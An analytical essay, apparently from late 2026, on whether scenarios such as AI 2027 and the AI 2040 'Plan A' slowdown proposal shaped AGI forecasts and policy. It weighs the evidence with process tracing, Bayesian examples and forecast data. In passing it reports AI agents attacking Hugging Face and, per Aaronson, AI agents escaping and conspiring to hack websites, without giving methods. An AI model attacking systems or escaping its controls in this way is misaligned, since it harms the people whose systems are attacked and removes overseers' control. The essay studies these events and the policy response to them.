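A policy that fails in every plausible story is probably bad, but success in one story doesn't show that a policy is good, because a skilled writer can make a bad one succeed. The team admits this and warns that writers may come to overestimate the chance of a future they have described in detail, as the conjunction fallacy would suggest. A common safeguard is to use several futures. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting stories. It leaves British policy out of all five so that departments can test their own proposals in each.

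### From forecast to recommendation

The team applied the method to itself in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which came out on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, describe it as what they think should happen, not what will. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and China make a deal in 2029 and delay it until 2040. The scenario compares five choices for America:

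- **Plan D** is the default, in which companies race as fast as they can.
- **Plan C** uses up America's lead of a few months to slow down a little for safety.
- **Plan B** also slows China against its will, by anything from export controls to missile strikes.
- **Plan A** is a slowdown that both countries can verify.
- **Plan S** shuts everything down.

Under Plan A, new chips for AI research go to special data centres, where inspectors from several countries watch the work and publish it. Ordinary data centres keep serving customers in private, but the connections between their chips are too slow for efficient training. Publishing the research makes cheating harder to hide. It also helps other companies and countries catch up, so that nobody ends up with the only superintelligence.

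The deal creates its own danger because the world keeps building chips while the deal holds. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes research about three times as fast, so a hundred times makes it about ten times as fast. If the final step to superintelligence would take a year with today's chips, it would take about five weeks with a hundred times the computing power. Plan A therefore gives both governments switches that can destroy the new data centres if the deal collapses. As a cruder backup, America builds its centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

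Under the proposal, AI still changes the world quickly. By the mid-2030s the economy doubles about once a year and only 8% of Americans do paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Semafor nevertheless summarised the proposal as a temporary pause in frontier research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it includes some pauses but mainly increases AI's abilities in a controlled way through the 2030s.

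### How specialists received Plan A

Plan A impressed many people who already expected superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects dozens of responses. Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagreed with parts of the plan but liked its emphasis on sharing research. Nate Soares called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, though he doubted it would work as written. He hoped that trying it would produce enough evidence to convince leaders to switch to Plan S.

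Others rejected the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole thing so implausible that he didn't know where to start. The writer Ramez Naam thought its controls on computing violated the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for speech and privacy, and called it a recipe for authoritarianism. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought most of this disagreement was about how soon superintelligence would come. He suggested that the two sides agree now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. European officials reached a similar idea after RAND's exercises. But as Mowshowitz says, it is hard to see who would enforce such an agreement.

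The criticism that matters most for scenario scrutiny comes from Friedman, who argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario can't test a policy if it simply assumes the political change the policy needs. Kokotajlo readily admits that the government in the story does what his team recommends. That assumption is reasonable if the question is what would happen after a deal. But scrutiny is also supposed to catch plans in which someone ignores their own incentives for no clear reason, and the hardest part of this plan is getting two rival governments to sign a deal.

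The authors don't expect Plan A to happen. Friedman reports that they individually gave it a 3% to 15% chance, and put the chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. By August, according to Lawfare's host, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut Plan D from 30% to 20%, because of the Hugging Face incident. At 18%, the chance that the countries make the deal and it lasts ten years without collapsing or being seriously impaired is about 9%. At least 7 of the 10 percentage points that Plan D lost must have gone to outcomes other than Plan A.

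Kokotajlo also regrets that almost nothing important happens in the plot until the deal with China. He now thinks serious regulation at home would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. He thought Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had helped improve the plan, might be right that talking so much about a race reinforces it.

### Plan A in Washington

No bill, official document or speech by an office-holder seems to have adopted any part of Plan A by name. The closest is Kokotajlo's own request to senators in September for more transparency and less computing power for AI research. Sanders's proposed ban is closer to Plan S than to Plan A.

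On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. No public source seems to connect that bill with Plan A. According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), published later that month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

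In a forum thread on the plan *AI 2040* (2026), Toby Tremlett guessed that politicians' staff read such documents and that writing them makes the authors more likely to be asked for advice. He doubted that Bernie Sanders would have interviewed Kokotajlo if Kokotajlo hadn't written *AI 2027*.

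## How far shifts in timelines and policy can be credited to scenarios

Tremlett's guess about Sanders and Kokotajlo is about what would have happened if Kokotajlo had never written AI 2027. All claims of influence involve a counterfactual like this, and nobody can rerun the past to check them. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and by autumn 2026 politicians and newspapers were paying far more attention to AI takeover, but that sequence is weak evidence that the scenario caused the attention.

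### Why the order of events proves little

A scenario and the attention that follows it can have a common cause. Rapid progress in AI gave Kokotajlo's team a reason to write AI 2027, a month-by-month story, and gave officials and journalists their own reasons to take an interest in AI. If progress had stalled in 2024, officials and journalists would have been less interested in 2026, and AI 2027 might not have been written.

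Companies also release new models so often that almost any publication date falls close to a release. OpenAI released GPT-4o three weeks before *Situational Awareness*, o3 two weeks after AI 2027, and GPT-5 about six weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The timing alone doesn't show whether someone who became worried in May 2025 was reacting to AI 2027 or to o3.

Comparing a scenario's readers with non-readers doesn't show how much it changed readers' views, because people who already share its outlook may be more likely to read it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people who finished AI 2027 expect AGI by 2030, compared with 20% of other people. If 58% of those readers already expected it before they started, the story raised the share by only 2 percentage points, but the comparison would suggest an effect of 40 points.

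Many people who report on the influence of scenarios have something to gain if it appears large. The AI Futures Project and MIRI both described their reach in appeals for money, and funders of scenarios have an interest in showing that their grants were well spent. Sympathetic commentators can also overstate influence. In the contents list of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz introduced Vance's remark by advising readers to write that essay, because someone like the vice president might read it. He drew a general lesson from one sentence by Vance.

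People have reasons both to overstate and to understate the influence of scenarios. An opponent of AI regulation would rather trace the demand for it to science fiction than to a real security failure. An official who was alarmed by a thriller may prefer to credit Nobel laureates.

### Process tracing

Historians and political scientists often have to explain a single decision that nobody can repeat. One method is process tracing, which means working out what evidence each possible cause would have left and then looking for it. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, the political scientist David Collier (2011) describes four tests for this evidence. (He is not the Collier who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book.) The tests differ in whether failing one rules out a claim and whether passing one confirms it.

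| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example for a scenario and an official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | The official uses a phrase from the scenario |
| Hoop | Still possible | Ruled out | The official came across the scenario before changing position |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less likely | A memo from the time gives the scenario as the reason |
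| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and rival causes ruled out | Ruled out | Complete records show the old view, the reading, the new view and no other influence |

The hoop test is the most useful of these for AI scenarios because it needs only dates. Dates rule out the film clip as the source of Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act, and AI 2027 as the source of Vance's opposition to cautious regulation. Passing the test is less informative, because thousands of officials had the chance to read AI 2027 before autumn 2026 and most of them presumably didn't.

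Collier teaches the method with "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story in which a guard dog stays quiet while someone takes a racehorse from its stable. The silence is a clue because the dog would have barked at a stranger. It is a much weaker clue when nobody mentions AI 2027 at a congressional hearing, because a politician who had read it might well keep quiet about it to avoid sounding foolish.

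In a 2019 addendum, Collier adds that rival explanations don't always exclude each other, and recommends Bayesian methods for weighing evidence. For example, a senator could act because of a hacking incident, but understand the incident in a certain way because of a scenario. Bayesian methods are useful here because most of the available evidence is informative but not conclusive, and they help us judge how much it should change our minds.

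### An example with invented figures

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a claim after some evidence comes in. Write *I* for "the scenario changed this official's position" and *E* for the evidence:

P(I given E) = P(I) × P(E given I) / [P(I) × P(E given I) + P(not I) × P(E given not I)]

In this invented example, 100 officials have changed their position on AI, and a scenario was responsible in 20 cases. If we know nothing else about one of these officials, the probability that a scenario was responsible is 20%.

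Now suppose the official says "I read it". Perhaps 90% of the 20 officials whom the scenario influenced would say so, or 18 people. But the scenario is famous, so perhaps 50% of the other 80 would say so too, or 40 people. Of the 58 who say they read it, the scenario influenced 18, or 31%. The remark raises the probability that the scenario influenced the official from 20% to 31%, but something else was still probably responsible.

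A dated memo that cites the scenario as the reason is rarer than the remark but stronger evidence. Suppose that 30% of the influenced officials would leave such a memo (6 people), and 2% of the others (1.6 people). The probability that the scenario influenced an official who left one is then 6 out of 7.6, or 79%. The memo is 15 times as likely if the scenario was responsible as if it was not, compared with 1.8 times for the remark.

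Failing to find a memo is only weak evidence that an official was not influenced. Among the same 100 officials, 14 of the 20 who were influenced and about 78 of the 80 who were not would leave no memo. Finding no memo therefore lowers the probability of influence only from 20% to 15%.

The answer is sensitive to the 2%, which may be too low because officials sometimes cite a well-known work to support a decision they have already made. If 10% of uninfluenced officials would do that, the memo raises the probability of influence only to 43%. If we keep the 2% but lower the starting probability from 20% to 5%, the memo raises it only to 44%. So a researcher who finds such a memo should check what the official was saying the week before.

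Newsletters, podcasts and funding appeals have quoted Vance's remark many times, but the quotations all come from one sentence in one interview, so the repetition adds no evidence.

### Forecasters' dates

If AI 2027 persuaded people that AGI was near, the effect could show up on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events and update their answers. It has run two relevant questions for years. One is about "weakly general" AI, which must do things like solve school mathematics problems from a picture and explore an old video game. The other, harder question is about general AI, which must also have physical skills such as assembling a model car.

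The biggest change in Metaculus's median forecast on the easier question came well before any of the three works. The median was 2050 in early 2020 and later fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. In summer or autumn 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027. The crowd's date for this milestone has therefore been later since the scenarios appeared than it was before.

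The median for the harder question has moved more recently:

| When | Median date for general AI | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | 2032–33 | AI 2027 (April), the 80,000 Hours film (July), GPT-5 (August), the book (September) |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | Several model releases that month |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | The same releases |
| Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 | Anthropic's Mythos (April), *AI 2040* and the Hugging Face attack (July) |

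The 2025 figure is approximate and comes from the newsletter *AGI Timelines*. The newsletter gives a median of 2031 for February 2026, while saved copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* show April 2033 on 26 February and September 2032 in mid-March. The latest reading may predate the Hugging Face attack, so the attack may not explain any of the change.

Even so, the timing of the shifts doesn't suggest that scenarios changed this crowd's forecasts. The median hardly changed in the months when AI 2027, the film and the book came out, then moved closer by almost two years between March and the autumn of 2026. *AGI Timelines* attributes the smaller shift in February to new models. In 2025, AI 2027 may have made the median earlier while disappointment with GPT-5 made it later by the same amount. A simpler explanation is that people who forecast AI as a hobby already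 knew the arguments in AI 2027 and were waiting for evidence.

These forecasters also haven't accepted the "race" ending. They give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. But only 168 people have answered that question, and they have little incentive to take the possibility seriously, since a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded.

Surveys of experts are less helpful because researchers rarely repeat them. The best-known shift also came months before the first of the three works. AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would outperform people at every task, and the date by which they gave this a 50% chance moved from 2060 in its 2022 survey to 2047 in its 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. There seems to be no public survey that asked the same researchers the same question in early 2025 and again in late 2026.

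Timelines can also shift in response to measurements, as forecasts by Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, illustrate. Both already knew the story in detail, yet their dates moved later in the nine months after publication and then earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The team defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Its next update reported slightly shorter timelines again. The team bases these forecasts largely on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. If measurements can change the forecasts of people who wrote the scenario, in both directions, they can presumably change the forecasts of people who have never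 read it.

### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

People who explain why they changed their minds are better evidence than a median. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is an unusually good case because the date of his exposure is certain. He interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander for about three hours when AI 2027 came out. The interview did not persuade him. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he describes himself as one of the main people who spent the last year and a half arguing that models' poor ability to learn limits how useful they are, so he must have begun at about the time of the interview.

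On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected superintelligence by 2030. Early that year, he would have put it at least most of a decade away. Most of this change had come in the previous three months. He also thought AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

Much of Patel's explanation is about mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask deep new questions. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and argues that AI research needs it even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians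 want to understand things, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, which it can test by experiment.

Patel also had figures from inside the companies. METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Patel had private conversations as well. Hashim and Irwin report that he told the *New York Times* in October about a friend at Anthropic who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months.

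The timing supports the reasons Patel gives for changing his mind. He had known AI 2027 for about 19 months without accepting its dates, and he changed his mind within weeks of the mathematical results. The scenario's writers might still deserve some credit. Patel thanks one of them, Thomas Larsen, for working with him on significant parts of the essay, and its conclusion, that automated research will compress a great deal of progress into one year, is also the central idea of AI 2027. But the acknowledgement doesn't show whether Larsen helped to change Patel's mind or started working with him afterwards. The limited evidence is consistent with Patel having learned partly from people like Larsen how progress could speed up, and having been convinced by events that it would.

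The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives similar reasons in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026). He recalls that twenty years ago many scientists would have expected clear warnings before an AI takeover, such as AI agents escaping and conspiring to hack websites, or AI solving a Millennium Prize problem. By September 2026 both had happened, so he thinks those scientists should now be alarmed. This is a good way to change one's mind, because it ties belief to events that people could specify beforehand. It would be more convincing if somebody had written the conditions down at the time.

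Exposure to a scenario still doesn't guarantee agreement with it. On 27 November Patel released a discussion between Kokotajlo and another researcher, Ege Erdil, described in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%. Erdil put it at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. But they agreed that society needs a workable plan, and that America should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty. A scenario could therefore influence policy without persuading anyone of its dates.

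### The sources of von der Leyen's claim

On 20 May 2025, the day before the Vance interview came out, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told a budget conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. A LessWrong post, *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, presented this as a sign that the range of acceptable opinion on AI policy had shifted significantly.

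This claim came in the same week, when AI 2027 was seven weeks old and getting a lot of attention, but the people the European Commission named as sources for it don't include Kokotajlo or any of his co-authors. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) requested the documents behind the claim and waited about three months for an answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people: the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, Nvidia head Jensen Huang and OpenAI head Sam Altman.

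The date in the speech also fits Amodei's forecast better than AI 2027. "Next year" meant 2026, and Amodei had written in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as then. In AI 2027, most of the dramatic progress comes a year later, and its authors' median forecasts were later still. The Commission had also been writing about AGI before the scenario could have influenced it. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) quotes the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The Commission released that plan on 9 April 2025, six days after AI 2027, and must have drafted most of it before the scenario came out.

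The list may be unreliable, though, because at least one link in the Commission's answer came from ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. Officials may have compiled the list after the request arrived, to justify a line whose real origin nobody remembered. If so, the list shows which sources the Commission was willing to name, and it might omit AI 2027 even if a speechwriter had read the scenario that spring.

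Critics were selective as well. In November, AI researchers asked von der Leyen to retract the statement in a letter reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), which more than 200 academics eventually signed. They blamed the marketing of Amodei, Huang and Altman and left out Bengio, who runs no AI company and has spent years warning about the technology. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports a spokesperson's reply that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. This claim is much weaker than the one in the speech and needs no scenario to support it.

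Company heads are the most likely source of von der Leyen's claim, directly or through the press. The case also shows why document requests are useful, because without one, the seven-week gap between the publication of AI 2027 and her claim would have looked like decent evidence that AI 2027 was her source.

### Rival causes in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, American politicians were proposing bans, emergency powers and new regulators for AI. This was seventeen months after AI 2027 was published and a year after the book, and much else had happened in that time.

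| When (2026) | Rival cause | What it explains that the scenarios don't |
|---|---|---|
| July | AI agents attack Hugging Face | Why alarm rose that summer, and why proposals deal with incidents and shutdown |
| 28 July to 8 September | Staff letter, then Jacob Coxon's resignation | Why politicians could cite people with inside knowledge |
| 12 September | Amodei and Altman call for a slowdown | Why supporting limits no longer meant opposing the whole industry |
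| All year | Fears about jobs and data centres | Why politicians with no interest in takeover wanted to act |
| September and October | Campaign money | Why candidates had less to lose by supporting regulation |

The attack on Hugging Face best explains the timing of the government's response, and it also fits the content. President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October. According to Hashim and Irwin, the task force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and asked the Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up a way to report incidents. A government would want these measures after learning of a serious incident. Either AI 2027 or the attack might have inspired the part about controlling models.

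On 10 September, International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) described Coxon's resignation as the latest catalyst for calls in Congress to regulate AI. Coxon resigned on the same day that OpenAI announced its solution to the Millennium Prize problem, so it is hard to separate the effect of a warning about powerful AI from the effect of a demonstration of it, even in that week.

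The company heads' calls for a slowdown influenced the debate in a way no outside author could have, because they came from people with money to lose. The calls had less effect on the companies. At the end of September, Kokotajlo told senators that Amodei, Altman and Musk all agreed on pacing AI but hadn't meaningfully done it. He suggested judging their seriousness by whether progress towards automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic visibly slowed down.

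Job fears and data centres brought people into the AI debate who weren't worried about takeover. In August, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that several separate trends were reinforcing one another. Parts of the government had noticed the danger of AI hacking, midterm candidates were looking for visible symbols of what angered their voters, and people were adopting AI very quickly. He wasn't sure whether these trends would merge into one big story or fade separately. He expected many politicians to stay quiet until after the elections and then feel they had to act in 2027. None of this depends on anyone having read a scenario such as AI 2027.

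Money is the hardest of these causes to interpret, because both sides had funding. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin report that it had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a candidate in New York. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed aggressive federal regulation of AI companies. The group also gave $200,000 in support of Nathaniel Moran, the Texas congressman whose remarks in June 2025 had sounded much like AI 2027 and who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

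Groups on the other side were spending heavily by then. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Public First, which Anthropic supports, gave $3 million to a group backing the Californian candidate Scott Wiener. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed some of the safety groups' money. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash among OpenAI staff. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future's main mistake was failing to foresee the AI incidents and the reaction to them.

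These five causes are therefore not independent. The attack prompted many of the staff warnings, the warnings put pressure on the company heads, and staff also influenced the flow of campaign money. Most of the sequence could have followed from the events of one week in July. Scenarios might have contributed to some of the steps, for example by helping a researcher decide that the attack was worth resigning over, but the sequence can be explained without them.

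Scenarios can be credited only with effects that the attack alone doesn't explain. One candidate is how people interpreted it. Some politicians saw the attack as an early case of losing control of AI, when they could have seen it as an ordinary security failure at one company, to be handled with a fine and better passwords. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and wanted to ban both superintelligence and AI that improves itself. He could have got that idea from the scenarios, but he could also have got it from Sanders, Hinton, Coxon or *Terminator*.

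### The best case on each side

Supporters of the scenarios can argue that this kind of influence takes time. In 2025, AI 2027 gave specialists such as Boaz Barak at OpenAI a common example to argue about, and it made its authors better known. By late 2026, Kokotajlo had testified to the Senate and appeared on Patel's podcast again, and Larsen had helped Patel write an essay for a large audience. When the attack came, the team had already published a detailed plan for a slowdown that same month. Similarly, *WarGames* mattered in 1983 largely because people who understood the problem already had a draft. On this view, it is no surprise that forecasts and polls hardly moved in 2025, because the scenario was preparing people to react to events that had not happened yet.

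This is plausible, but someone could use it to defend any publication that was followed by a crisis, so it needs a prediction that could turn out to be false. Nobody seems to have checked the obvious one, which is that officials who had read a scenario before July 2026 reacted to the attack sooner, or proposed different remedies, than similar officials who hadn't.

Sceptics can offer another explanation for each effect credited to the scenarios. In autumn 2026, politicians talked about superintelligence and self-improving AI, which are much older ideas, and not about Agent-4. Kokotajlo had appeared in the *New York Times* as a former OpenAI employee with a grievance a year before AI 2027, and that alone might have got him invited to the Senate. According to a comment under his testimony, he appeared alongside Paul Ohm and Chris Painter, neither of whom is known for a takeover story. As for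 readiness, METR had already spent years learning how to investigate dangerous models, and Congress has not adopted the AI 2027 team's plan.

Sceptics can also point out that an official who feels misled by one forecast, as Sriram Krishnan reportedly did, may discount the next warning. A full account of influence has to subtract such cases, which people who raise money for scenarios have no reason to collect.

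The sceptics have the stronger case on timelines. Forecasters didn't change their estimates when the scenarios came out, and Patel and Aaronson both point to what AI had done. The case on access is more evenly balanced. Kokotajlo might have reached the Senate without the scenario, but Sanders, Patel, Lawfare and Douthat could all have chosen other former OpenAI staff, and it is unlikely that they all chose him for reasons unrelated to his famous scenario.

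### Evidence that would decide

Interviews with congressional staff would be the quickest way to learn more. Aides read documents and draft bills, and far fewer people have asked them about AI 2027 than have asked its authors. An interviewer should first ask an aide how the member's position developed, without naming any scenario, and then ask about particular works. They should also request dated emails and drafts, because people's accounts change as they retell them. The interviews should include offices that didn't change their position. If aides there had read AI 2027 just as often, reading it probably didn't cause the other offices to change.

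Document requests like the ICCL's could help show whether scenarios influenced government departments. In the United States, such requests would miss some of the most relevant people, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress or the vice president's office.

Researchers could also count how often official records cite each work. They should include written testimony, which printed transcripts often leave out, and divide the count by the total number of documents about AI. If, for example, 5 of 500 such documents cited AI 2027 in 2025 and 12 of 2,000 did in 2026, the count would have more than doubled while the rate fell from 1% to 0.6%. Researchers would also have to read the citations, since a footnote that mentions the scenario as one forecast among many is weaker evidence of influence than a paragraph that gives it as the reason for a bill. Even a careful count would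 miss anyone who read the scenario and decided not to mention it.

An experiment would avoid most of these problems. A foundation could send a printed scenario to a random half of a group of legislators and nothing to the other half, then compare how many in each half later sponsored a bill on controlling AI. Keen readers couldn't select themselves into the group that received the scenario, and a hacking incident would affect both halves equally.

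Congress is too small for this to work well. If 5% of members would sponsor such a bill anyway, an experiment on all 535 would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if the mailing raised the figure to about 12%, a large effect for an unsolicited booklet. The roughly 7,400 state legislators are a more promising group because the experiment could detect a rise from 5% to about 6.6%. Legislators who received the booklet would talk to those who didn't, so the true effect might be somewhat larger than the measured one. The foundation would also have to publish the result even if legislators ignored the booklets.
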